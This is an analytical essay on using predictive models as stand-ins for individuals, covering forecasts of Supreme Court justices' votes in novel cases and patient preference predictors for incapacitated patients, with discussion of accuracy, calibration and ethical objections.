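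3. The model writes rules for when each trait matters and in which direction it should move the prediction. The researchers then fix the rules and test them on new people and new products.

Two of the six suggested traits, restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, were kept. Together they used only seven of a person's survey answers. For 30 new people and 20 new products, a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, predicted 57 percent of the choices correctly from the full survey record and 62 percent from the two traits. The people had also answered the same questions again in a later survey, and the model predicted 56 percent of those answers correctly from the full record and 63 percent from the traits. Larger models that read the full record did not significantly outperform the small model with the two traits.

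This is good evidence that twins can fail to use information they already have. The remaining gap is large, since the people repeated their own choices 85 percent of the time. Deng and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same person's answers, but that comparison doesn't show how much either adds to a demographic baseline. Some of the improvement may come from the rules, which are the same for everybody.

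If relevance is what matters, justices should be easier to individualize than the people in these surveys. Peng and colleagues' twins had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality tests and reasoning puzzles, whereas a justice's record consists of the same kind of decision the model has to predict. The advantage is greatest when the next case resembles earlier ones. Deng and colleagues likewise claim success only for new people and new products within a single pricing task.

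## Where prediction fails on novel cases

A justice's past votes are the best guide to the next vote when the cases are alike. A novel case raises an issue, or a conflict between considerations, that is absent or rare in the justice's record. A model then has to apply a pattern from past votes to a kind of case where nobody has seen the justice follow it.

### How a case can be new

A case may raise an issue on which the justice has rarely voted. Stiglitz gives the example of Indian law, on which the Court takes few cases. A model then has little to learn from, so it predicts the most common outcome, which at the Supreme Court is a vote to reverse.

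Suppose 65 percent of all votes are to reverse, or odds of about 1.86 to one. If some feature of the case is 1.5 times as common among votes to affirm as among votes to reverse, the odds fall to 1.24 to one, and the model still gives reversal a 55 percent chance. The feature would have to be almost twice as common among votes to affirm for the model to predict that the justice will affirm. On an unfamiliar issue the model has learned no such associations, so its forecast stays near 65 percent. That is a sensible guess, but it is based on how the Court usually votes and uses hardly any information about the justice.

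A case can also create a conflict between two commitments that used to lead to the same vote. A justice who reads statutes literally and tends to side with prosecutors can do both in most criminal cases, as in the earlier example of the judge with 40 cases. When the wording favours the defendant, the justice has to choose between them, and the old votes may not show which one the justice will choose. A model will tend to predict the vote that fits whichever commitment predicted more of the old votes.

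A model can fail when the legal vocabulary stays the same but the politics around it changes. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that requires websites with sexually explicit material to check their visitors' ages. In recent years, conservative justices had often used the First Amendment's protection of speech to oppose government regulation, and Stiglitz's model predicted that Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would vote against the law. Instead, Thomas wrote the opinion upholding it for a 6–3 majority that included Alito. Stiglitz suggests that the model had learned to associate free-speech arguments with conservative votes, but in this case the conservatives favoured the regulation.

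Finally, the Court may decide a case on a procedural ground. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), an appeals court had overturned a decision by the federal nuclear regulator. The Supreme Court reversed because the law didn't entitle the challenger to bring the case, so it never decided whether the regulator had acted lawfully. Thomas and Alito dissented and would have ruled against the regulator. A model that has learned each justice's attitude toward federal agencies is well prepared to predict votes on whether the regulator acted lawfully, but not on whether the challenger could bring the case.

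Stiglitz thinks such rulings help explain the errors in lopsided cases, and cites *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* and *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, both unanimous. They are imperfect examples because the Court took both cases to settle a question about the courts' jurisdiction, so a forecaster who read the briefs would have known that procedure was the main issue.

### Easy famous cases and hard technical ones

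The table breaks down the accuracy of Stiglitz's model in the 2024 term by the size of the majority. The last column gives the results of the human crowd on FantasySCOTUS. (It leaves out the one 6–2 case, which both got right.)

| Final vote | Cases | Model: votes right | Model: outcomes right | Crowd: outcomes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| 8–1 | 3 | 75% | 100% | 67% |
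| 7–2 | 10 | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| 6–3 | 9 | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| 5–4 | 8 | 68% | 75% | 75% |

The model did best in 6–3 cases, better even than in unanimous ones. Many 6–3 cases divide the six Republican appointees from the three Democratic ones. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, for example, religious parents wanted to withdraw their children from lessons that used LGBT-themed books. The well-known political division that makes such a case controversial also makes the votes easy to predict. In a dispute over the wording of a fraud statute, the justices may start with weaker views and be more open to persuasion.

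The timing of decisions fits this explanation. The Court tends to release its most controversial rulings in June, at the end of the term. The model got about 90 percent of the June outcomes right, compared with 67 percent of those from March to May, although it had no information about when the Court would decide each case.

The model also gets famous cases wrong. It mispredicted *Paxton*, a June case, and *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court unanimously upheld a law that threatened to ban the app. It correctly predicted only one of the six unanimous affirmances, which included *TikTok*, and neither of the two 5–4 affirmances. Stiglitz attributes these errors to the model falling back on predicting reversal when other signals are weak.

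The figures for unanimous cases are inconsistent. Five wrong outcomes in 23 cases would mean an accuracy of at most 78 percent, but Stiglitz's table gives 87 percent.

All of these comparisons rest on very few cases. The model got eight of nine outcomes right in 6–3 cases and six of ten in 7–2 cases, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time. The 170 individual votes in those cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because predictions for votes in the same case tend to be right or wrong together. The crowd also struggled with the 7–2 cases, so the difficulty probably lies partly in the cases themselves.

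Cases can be hard to predict even when their subject is common. The Court regularly hears criminal procedure cases, yet the model got only six of ten outcomes right in them, compared with 11 of 12 in cases about judicial power. One explanation is that judges have more discretion in criminal procedure. Another is that defendants facing prison will pursue arguments that are unlikely to succeed, where a company would drop them or settle. If so, a justice can keep facing new arguments even on a familiar subject.

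### The statute's text against the prosecution

In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man had been convicted under a statute that prohibits false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. The Court held that the statute does not cover statements that are misleading but true. For example, a borrower with three loans who mentions only the first may mislead a bank without saying anything false.

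Stiglitz's model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, but both voted for the defendant. Stiglitz suggests that the model may have given too much weight to their usual scepticism towards criminal defendants and too little to their textualism, the practice of following a statute's words.

But all nine justices voted for Thompson, including some who are not known as textualists. The wording may have been clear enough to persuade almost any judge. In that case, the model underestimated the strength of a legal argument, which is a different mistake from mispredicting how two particular justices rank their commitments.

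Alito's reason for the vote would matter in the next case. If he puts text first, a stand-in should vote against the prosecution whenever the wording favors the defendant, even if the reading is close. If he voted that way only because the wording was very clear, his sympathy for prosecutors might decide a closer case. One vote can't establish which explanation is right, though an opinion explaining the vote could help.

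A forecaster can add Thomas's surprising vote to the record and retrain the model. If the model had voted in his place, the record would instead contain a vote for the prosecution, and retraining on it would reinforce the mistake.

### Gorsuch and Kavanaugh swap sides

Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh attended the same school, clerked for the same justice in the same term, and were appointed by the same president. Yet they took opposite sides in two cases on presidential power decided about two months apart, and swapped sides between them, as Next Big Idea Club describes. In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Court ruled 6–3 against President Trump's attempt to take control of the National Guard in Illinois, with Kavanaugh in the majority and Gorsuch in dissent. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled 6–3 against Trump's worldwide tariffs, with Gorsuch in the majority and Kavanaugh in dissent. Each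 of the other seven justices took the same side, for or against Trump, in both cases.

No single ranking of the justices by their support for presidential power can produce both results. A ranking that places Kavanaugh as less supportive than Gorsuch fits only the first case, and the reverse ranking fits only the second. But any ranking that keeps the other seven in order needs to get only one of the 18 votes wrong. A model could therefore score 94 percent on these two cases and still be wrong about what distinguishes the two justices.

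The cases raised different legal questions, so neither justice was necessarily inconsistent. The Guard case depended on a statute that lets a president call up the Guard when he can't execute the laws with "the regular forces". Kavanaugh agreed with the majority that this phrase probably means the military. The parties had argued mostly about other points until the Court asked for extra briefs on those words. The case was also an emergency application, which forecasters usually leave out of a justice's record.

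The tariff case concerned a law that allows the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency. As The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains, the justices split into three camps:

- John Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political importance.
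- Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that ordinary reading of the statute was enough to defeat the tariffs.
- Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would have upheld them.

Kavanaugh's dissent relied on historical practice, precedent and ordinary meaning, according to Oyez. The dissenters also argued that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to foreign affairs. Gorsuch objected that they had defended the doctrine before. They had done so against the Biden administration, for example in the environmental regulation case *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc v. Trump*.

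At least three rules fit the dissenters' votes in those earlier cases. The dissenters might apply the doctrine to every president, to every president except in foreign affairs, or only to Democratic presidents. All three rules called for the same vote because the cases involved a Democratic president's domestic programmes. The tariff case counts against the first rule, but it fits both the second, which the dissenters gave as their reason, and the third, which a critic might suspect. Those two rules would call for different votes in a dispute over a Democratic president's tariffs.

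A justice's own words could also mislead a forecaster. When the Court heard the challenge to Biden's student-loan forgiveness in 2023, Kavanaugh said that some of the Court's biggest mistakes had come from deferring to claims of emergency power, according to The Bulwark's *Which Conservative Justices Will Fall for Trump’s Tariff Power Grab?* A model that learned a general rule from that remark would have wrongly expected Kavanaugh to oppose the tariffs.

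### What forecasters expected in the tariff case

Many forecasters predicted the outcome correctly but were wrong about which justices would form the majority. After oral argument, James Lucier, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, expected Barrett, Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito to join the three liberals against the tariffs, and thought Kavanaugh and Roberts might uphold them (Fortune, 2025). Read as a 7–2 prediction, this had the right winner but put Thomas, Alito and Roberts on the wrong side. Trump's implied chance of winning on the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi fell from roughly 40 percent before the argument to about 25 percent after it.

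Voting statistics didn't consistently show which of the two justices was more likely to side with the liberals. Nine days before the decision, Feldman's *Which of Trump's Supreme Court nominees is the "weakest link"?* compared how often Trump's three appointees had done so since 2020. In 6–3 cases, Kavanaugh had sided with the liberals 31 percent of the time and Gorsuch 14 percent. In 5–4 cases, Gorsuch had done so 44 percent of the time and Kavanaugh 37 percent. Feldman wasn't forecasting the tariff vote, but anyone using these figures to do so would have needed to know the margin in advance. The vote was 6–3, and the figures for 6–3 cases wrongly suggested that Kavanaugh was more likely than Gorsuch to join the liberals.

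The case also shows how an outcome label can obscure the justices' votes on the tariffs. Legalytics' *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* explains that the Court decided two cases together. In *Trump v. V.O.S. Selections*, it affirmed a ruling against the tariffs. In *Learning Resources*, it set aside a similar ruling because the trial court had lacked jurisdiction. A model that sorts outcomes into "affirm" and "reverse" would usually count the second as a reversal, even though the Court rejected the tariffs in both cases.

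### Questions no court has answered

*The Path of Law* (Taboni, 2025) has a larger sample of new legal questions, drawn from the federal appeals courts. It covers 239 questions of first impression, on which a court has no binding precedent of its own. The questions concern criminal law, searches and freedom of speech. The regional appeals courts answered them 1,326 times and disagreed with one another on 83 questions (35 percent). On the others, every court that answered reached the same result, sometimes after learning from earlier rulings. A question can therefore be new without being especially hard to predict.

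Former law clerks told Taboni that judges in such cases were unsure how a new situation related to the preferences they already had, and seldom unsure about the facts. Taboni's example is a thermal camera that detects heat coming from a house. A judge may know how intrusive a search must be before she would exclude the evidence, but not how intrusive a search with this camera is.

In Taboni's model, *x* is how intrusive the search looks from the facts, ω (omega) is an unknown correction for what is new about the search, and *y* is the judge's threshold for excluding the evidence. The judge prefers to exclude the evidence if *x* + ω is at least *y*.

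Suppose *y* is 0.5, *x* is 0.45, and ω is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. Exclusion is then correct by her own standard only if ω is at least 0.05, which has a probability of 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 percent. Suppose also that she reaches the correct answer 80 percent of the time by studying the case. The probability that she votes to exclude the evidence is then 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.2, or 42.5 percent. A model given her exact standard, but not what she would conclude from studying the case, could at best predict that she would admit the evidence, and it would be right 57.5 percent of the time.

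In these cases, the ideological distance between two courts had almost no overall effect on how often they disagreed, because two opposite effects cancelled out. If a liberal court gave a liberal answer, a more conservative court was more likely to disagree the further apart they were. If the liberal court gave a conservative answer, greater distance made agreement more likely, presumably because a case that even liberals decide that way looks clear to conservatives. Taboni studied panels of judges and didn't test a forecasting model, so these results suggest why new questions are hard to predict but don't measure how much accuracy falls.

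Models handled the new technology in *Chatrie v. United States*, the cellphone-location case, fairly well. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) lists the three legal AI products' predictions for each justice, and UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* gives the actual line-up. Each product got eight of the nine votes right. Two wrongly predicted that Kavanaugh would dissent, and the third wrongly predicted that Barrett would be in the majority.

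The products were less accurate about the reasons. They predicted that many justices in the majority would object that judges had too little control over how the police narrowed down the location data. The Court held only that obtaining the data was a search, and left the lower court to decide whether the warrant made it reasonable. A stand-in that wrote opinions as well as casting votes might have ruled much more broadly than the Court did.

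### Would a model have missed Brown?

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court allowed "separate but equal" facilities. In the years before *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it became stricter about equality but declined to reconsider the rule. In *Brown*, it held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Stiglitz argues that a model trained on the history before *Brown* would probably have predicted that the families challenging segregation would lose, because it would have missed the change in society and in the Court's willingness to reconsider the rule.

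In this thought experiment, the prediction depends on what the model learned. A model that learned the Court's adherence to *Plessy* would have predicted defeat for the Black students. But Black students had won two cases about graduate and law schools in 1950, so a model that learned which side had been winning might have predicted another victory. It would have been right about the votes without foreseeing that the Court would abandon the rule in *Plessy*.

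Thurgood Marshall, who led the legal campaign against segregation and later became a justice, also doubted that there was a majority to overrule *Plessy*, so the example doesn't show that a model would have done worse than an expert. His side brought the case anyway, which gave the justices the chance to change the law. Stiglitz worries that people who trust forecasts will more often settle or never sue, so that courts get fewer such chances and the law adapts more slowly.

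Mistakes have more direct consequences when a model stands in for a judge. If nine models had voted in the justices' places in *Brown* and followed *Plessy*, they would have kept segregation lawful, whereas a wrong forecast would not have changed the ruling.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*, Sotomayor said successful forecasts show that the justices are "way too predictable" and may not be open enough to new ideas. But a justice who listens carefully and applies a sound rule consistently would also be predictable. Telling openness from stubbornness would require knowing how the justice responds to a good argument that the record doesn't contain.

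### When to hand the decision back

Stiglitz's model was right every time it was at least 75 percent confident, which suggests that a stand-in could decide such cases and return the rest to a person. The model's forecasts for the term roughly follow a bell curve, with an average chance of reversal of 65 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points, so about 14 of the 56 cases would reach that threshold. The model would then have been right in all 14 and in about 32 of the other 42.

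Even with a perfect score on 14 cases, the true error rate could still be almost 20 percent. Nearly all of those confident forecasts would be for reversal, so they provide little evidence about confident forecasts to affirm. The rule would also leave three-quarters of the cases to a person. These figures are for the Court's decisions, so a stand-in for one justice would need the same test on that justice's votes.

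The right threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be relative to the burden of asking the person. If *c* is that burden, *L* is the harm from a wrong decision, and *p* is the probability that the model is right, handing the case back is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. If a wrong decision is five times as bad as asking, the stand-in should hand back every case in which *p* is below 80 percent. The threshold would be much higher for a death sentence.

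This calculation works only if *p* is accurate for the case at hand, and good calibration overall doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 80 percent confidence and gets 76 of 90 right in familiar cases, but only four of ten in novel cases. With 80 correct predictions, it is perfectly calibrated overall but badly overconfident in the novel cases. With only a handful of novel cases a term, a researcher could take years to notice.

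A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Stiglitz distinguishes between the chance that a coin lands heads and our certainty about how the coin is weighted. A model may give a 50 percent chance because many similar cases have gone either way, or because its training data contains no similar case.

Stiglitz's method may help tell these apart. It runs the model several times on each vote, randomly switching off different parts of the model each time, and averages the results. Runs that give 49, 50 and 51 percent have the same average as runs that give 10, 50 and 90 percent, but the wider spread suggests that the model has little basis for its prediction. However, if the model learned a mistaken pattern from its training data, such as treating every free-speech argument as a conservative one, all the runs may share it and give similar but wrong results.

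Disagreement between separately built models may therefore be a better warning. In *Chatrie*, the three products disagreed only about Kavanaugh and Barrett, and all three predicted the other seven votes correctly. This is one case with one run per product, but it suggests a simple test for a stand-in. Its builders could keep several models that fit the justice's record about equally well and hand a case back when the models predict different votes. The test would miss cases in which all the models made the same wrong assumption.

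A lawyer could look for that kind of case without relying on the models' confidence. In *Thompson*, the lawyer would ask whether the justice had ever had to choose between following a statute's wording and siding with the prosecution. In the tariff case, the lawyer would ask whether the justice had ever applied the major questions doctrine to a Republican president or to foreign affairs. If the answer is no, the case should go back, however confident the models are.

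The person should probably judge a novel case before seeing the model's prediction. Roberts said in March 2026 that it might take a judge "a great deal of courage" to go against a confident forecast. A judge who sees the forecast first might follow it in the cases that need a fresh judgment.

Handing a case back also requires a justice who can decide it. That works if the justice is ill for a week, but not if the justice has died. When a seat is empty, the Court's remaining justices already decide cases without a stand-in, and if they tie, the lower court's ruling stands.

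## Predicting what a patient would have chosen

When a patient is in a coma and their kidneys are failing, someone else has to decide whether to start dialysis, and the decision can't wait. In many countries that person must follow the standard of substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. Medicine therefore already relies on people to predict a particular person's choice and act on the prediction.

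*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the standard's factual question from its moral claim. The factual question is what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances, if able to decide. The moral claim is that this decision is the right one. A more accurate model would help answer the factual question, but it couldn't show that the moral claim is true.

When patients can't say what treatment they want, doctors look first for an advance directive, a document in which the patient recorded those wishes beforehand. Many people never write one, and no directive covers every situation, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) point out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Without clear instructions, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative. If the patient didn't name one in advance, most US states have a standard order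 in which relatives qualify.

### How often relatives get it right

Researchers can't check a surrogate's prediction against a real decision, as they can with a forecast of a justice's vote. The patient can't say what they would choose, may die as a result of the decision, and, if they recover, may answer differently than they would have before. So researchers ask people who can still decide for themselves about hypothetical scenarios. In one study, patients imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake. They said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers.

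The same three researchers had earlier combined 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios and collected 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted 68 percent of the patients' choices correctly. Surrogates the patients had picked were no more accurate than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. *I Wish I Knew* cites evidence that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

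Some of the errors may come from surrogates' own views. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study of patients with dementia in which surrogates' recommendations seemed to depend partly on their own values and their assumptions about life with the disease.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time, but surrogates look worse against a stricter baseline.

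### A rule that ignores the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues built such a baseline from opinion surveys. In one national survey, 75 percent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other surveys suggested that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers even a 1 percent chance of an acceptable life. The resulting rule predicts that patients want treatment if they have at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise.

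The researchers tested the rule on the scenarios from their review that involved life-saving treatment and gave enough information to apply it. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 percent. Both scores are well above 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many scenarios gave no numerical odds, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal when the described outlook was negative and acceptance when it was positive. Reading a few descriptions differently could have changed the score slightly.

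The rule gives every patient in the same scenario the same answer, as the always-reverse rule does for every justice. People who had known the patient for years were therefore no more accurate overall than a rule that used no information about the individual patient, though they may have made different mistakes. Suppose 75 of 100 patients would refuse treatment in a permanent coma and 25 would want it. The rule would be right about the 75 and wrong about the 25. Relatives who were right about 62 of the 75 and 13 of the 25 would be equally accurate, but they would recognise about half of the patients with unusual wishes.

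### Adding facts about the patient

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, examined whether a more refined version, the patient preference predictor, was feasible. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Large surveys would record people's age, sex, religion, education and other characteristics, along with their attitudes, relevant experiences and choices in hypothetical medical scenarios. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. For an incapacitated patient, it would then estimate the probability that someone with the same characteristics would want a given treatment.

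Brian Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version based on the individual in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would fine-tune a language model on material by or about one patient, which could include emails, social media posts, health records, past treatment decisions and questionnaire answers. Relatives or doctors could then ask the model what the patient would want. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that they are still working on a prototype.

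Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues ran the closest test so far in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, a second used information likely to be in a health record, and a third also used information about the person's preferences. The researchers split the data into five parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other four.

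All three models predicted people's choices more accurately than those people's partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 percent. Even the demographic model beat the partners, so the result doesn't show that a model needs more than demographic information about a person to outperform a surrogate. The models were conventional statistical ones trained on survey answers, so the result also doesn't show whether a model could learn from a patient's writings.

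Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* comes closer to that idea. Cheng gave GPT-4 a sample of answers to questions about treatment and had it predict the answers to others. It was right about 70 percent of the time in two experiments. In a third, its accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample answers to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off. It did best when the options differed most obviously. A newer model than GPT-4 might do better. But Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describe the earlier 70 percent as accuracy in predicting average patients' choices, and treat it as an open question whether models can predict the choices of individuals who differ from one another.

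Earp and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that an interview about medical values might let a model match the 85 percent accuracy of Park and colleagues' digital twins, which would be much better than most surrogates. The comparison is misleading because the 85 percent is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, while the surrogates' 68 percent is not adjusted this way. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a model that scores 85 percent is right 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent, of the time. In the larger comparison by Peng and colleagues, giving a model hundreds of a person's answers barely improved its predictions over giving it a few demographic facts.

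On present evidence, a model can predict patients' choices in hypothetical scenarios about as well as their relatives can, and sometimes better. Most of the dispute is about whether doctors should use such a model even if it becomes much more accurate.

### Evidence about other people

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the original predictor with a well-known puzzle in law. A blue bus runs over and kills a man, and one company owns 99 percent of the blue buses in town. A civil court normally needs to find only that the company is more likely than not responsible. Yet many legal scholars think the 99 percent figure alone shouldn't be enough, because it gives no information about what this company's driver did. The same objection seems to apply to predicting that a patient would refuse a breathing tube from the fact that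 most similar people would refuse one.

Sharadin concludes that people who think statistics alone are a bad basis for a verdict should also worry about the predictor, but that any explanation that explains away the legal puzzle would probably work in medicine too.

Wendler and two colleagues deny that the cases are alike. In court, the statistic has to overturn a presumption that the company isn't liable. The predictor is meant for decisions where neither the medical facts nor the patient's known wishes favour one option, so there is no presumption to overturn. A family can also add what it knows about the patient, unless the hospital treats the prediction as binding. For a patient who has no family and left no evidence of their wishes, a statistic may be better than nothing.

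Whether a prediction has to overturn a default depends on the treatment. Doctors normally attempt CPR unless they have clear reason to think the patient didn't want it, so a prediction that a patient would refuse CPR has to overturn that default. Starke and colleagues' models predict patients' choices about CPR.

Greater accuracy doesn't answer Sharadin's objection, since 99 percent is already far more than a civil court requires. Data about the individual patient does help, if the prediction depends on it. Starke and Jox warned that a language model fine-tuned on one patient might still default to the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that testing can settle. One simple test would be to replace the patient's records with those of a similar person and see how often the prediction changes.

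Prior consent is a better answer for patients who gave it, because someone who chose to have doctors rely on the predictor can hardly object that it uses statistics. But patients with no family and no directive, for whom the predictor would be most useful, can't have consented. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, adds that there may be several reasonable models for such a patient, which include different characteristics or weigh them differently. Suppose a model that uses age and religion gives a 60 percent chance that the patient wants a breathing tube, and one that also uses income gives 45 percent. If the two are about equally accurate overall, accuracy doesn't settle which one to follow, and someone else has to decide whether income should count.

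### The patient's own reasons

A prediction can also be right for reasons the patient would reject. The philosopher Stephen John imagines Jane, an elderly woman who has been an observant Catholic all her life. Her age and her religion might both help predict her choice, but she might regard only her religion as a reason for it. If doctors relied on her age, they would be deciding for her for a reason she doesn't accept.

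Wendler and his two colleagues reply that a predictor uses age as evidence of what Jane wants, not as a reason for wanting it. They describe a patient who disliked having others judge her by her birthplace. The predictor has a 75 percent chance of choosing the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and a 55 percent chance if it doesn't. They argue that her autonomy favours using it, because the treatment becomes part of her life and the surrogate's reasoning doesn't. The surrogate still has to weigh this against her wish to keep her birthplace out of the decision.

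They also imagine a game show in which you win a million dollars if your spouse correctly guesses your treatment choices. They say most people would want the spouse to use whatever method worked best. That seems right, but the prize depends only on correct answers, so the example leaves out anything else a patient might value about how relatives decide.

The reply wouldn't justify using a model that bases a judge's vote on which circuit the case came from, because lawsuits should be decided on their merits. But Jane's treatment should depend on what she wants, and her age may be good evidence of that.

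Starke and Jox object more broadly to the personalised version because they think that respecting a patient means understanding the personal reasoning behind the patient's preferences, which requires experience of the person. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives' low accuracy suggests they seldom have this understanding either, and that a language model can offer reasons for people to assess. For example, it might cite an email from 1990 in which the patient, upset that a friend's father couldn't speak after a stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

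The email would be valuable evidence mainly because a relative can read it. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its prediction, and if it cites no document, the family has little to check. Individual data therefore resolves this objection only to the extent that it gives people evidence they can assess themselves. Greater accuracy is enough for patients who care only about the result, and asking patients for consent would help identify them.

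There is also disagreement about what the model should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with the ethicist Ben Schwan that it should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. They wouldn't withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient merely because the patient would have refused them out of a terror of needles.

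This answer is humane, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. The tests count a prediction as correct when it matches what people say they would choose, so a model that correctly ignored a patient's fear of needles would score lower than one that predicted the refusal. To prefer the first model, somebody has to know that the patient refused out of fear and not from a considered wish to avoid treatment. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating values from mistakes, and a larger record of choices won't solve it by itself.

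### Who decides

Some people may care more about who decides for them than about whether the decision is the one they would have made. A father might want his daughter to decide, even knowing she could get it wrong, because he trusts her or because she will have to live with the outcome.

Wendler, Wesley and colleagues (2016) asked patients how they would want doctors to use a predictor if it made surrogates' predictions more accurate.

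| Preferred use of the predictor | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Give the prediction to the family | 54% |
| Follow the prediction unless the family objects | 18% |
| Follow the prediction even if the family objects | 7% |
| Don't use it | 15% |

Nearly 80 percent wanted doctors to use the predictor in some way, but only 7 percent wanted it to overrule their family. Most supported it as a source of advice, which is much weaker support than accepting it as a stand-in.

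Surrogates also want to keep control. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions, 21 of whom supported using a predictor. But interviewees commonly said that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals might use the predictions to deny expensive care. The other five had no use for a predictor because they had based their decisions on what they thought was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

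Better accuracy may still change some patients' minds, because many want their family involved on the assumption that the family knows their wishes. Wendler and his two colleagues cite survey evidence that only 21.8 percent give priority to family involvement when the family doesn't know. For that minority, neither accuracy nor individual data is an answer. The obvious remedy is to ask people in advance, perhaps in the directive itself, whether a relative or a predictor should have the last word. (Whether such permission is enough to give a model authority is a more general question.)

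A numerical prediction can be hard to ignore even when it is offered only as advice. Earp and colleagues discuss critics' worry that relatives who disagree with a prediction will feel obliged to prove it wrong. They suggest making the predictor optional and explaining to families that its output is one piece of evidence. They also think that a disagreement could usefully lead relatives to examine their own motives. It could, but the disagreement might also be very hard on a family in an intensive care unit, and nobody has yet tested which effect is more common.

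### Old messages and new illnesses

A personalised predictor has to learn from what the patient wrote, but people rarely write about breathing machines. Social media posts are a particularly doubtful source because many users show only the side of themselves they want others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person, that interviews and health records could replace posts, and that people may also say what sounds good in an advance directive. These are fair points, but even a sincere statement can be a poor guide to what someone wants after becoming ill.

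Most patients' end-of-life preferences stayed the same over time and through changes in health, but about 30 percent changed unpredictably, according to a review discussed in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. The surrogate studies don't account for such changes, because they compare a prediction with what the patient said at the time of the study. A surrogate or model could therefore score well in these studies and still follow a wish that the patient would have given up.

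People's preferences can change even without illness, as they consider more detailed situations. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), researchers had 15 people use five scenarios to train an AI agent to make medical decisions for them. Nine revised at least one stated preference. Their values about how they lived were mostly stable. Their goals for treatment, and how they weighed it against pain and cost, changed more often, especially when a scenario raised a new problem such as depending on others for care. The study was small and the participants were only imagining being incapacitated, but it suggests that a person's emails could give a model a good idea of their general values and much less idea of the trade-offs that treatment decisions often depend on.

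*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* turns this into a dilemma for the personalised predictor. If the patient left relevant statements, the family and doctors can use them without a predictor. If not, fine-tuning a model on irrelevant material won't help. The dilemma doesn't cover cases where the relevant statement is in one email among 30 years of correspondence and the family doesn't know it exists. A language model could be very useful for finding that email, but this requires only a search, and the family could then decide for themselves what the email meant.

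More writing of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. A high score on hypothetical questions doesn't show that a model can foresee a change of mind. Answers to questions about realistic scenarios are more relevant data about a patient, especially if the patient updates them as their health changes. A patient's consent to the use of old messages addresses privacy but doesn't make the messages a better guide.

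Earp and colleagues discuss using the predictor to draft an advance directive before the patient loses capacity. The patient could correct the draft, and each correction would show where the model was wrong, which no one can find out once the patient is unconscious. The draft might also persuade more people to complete a directive, which decades of campaigns have largely failed to do. However, Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Still, a patient who has read and corrected the draft has made their own decision, which doctors can follow without relying on the model's prediction.

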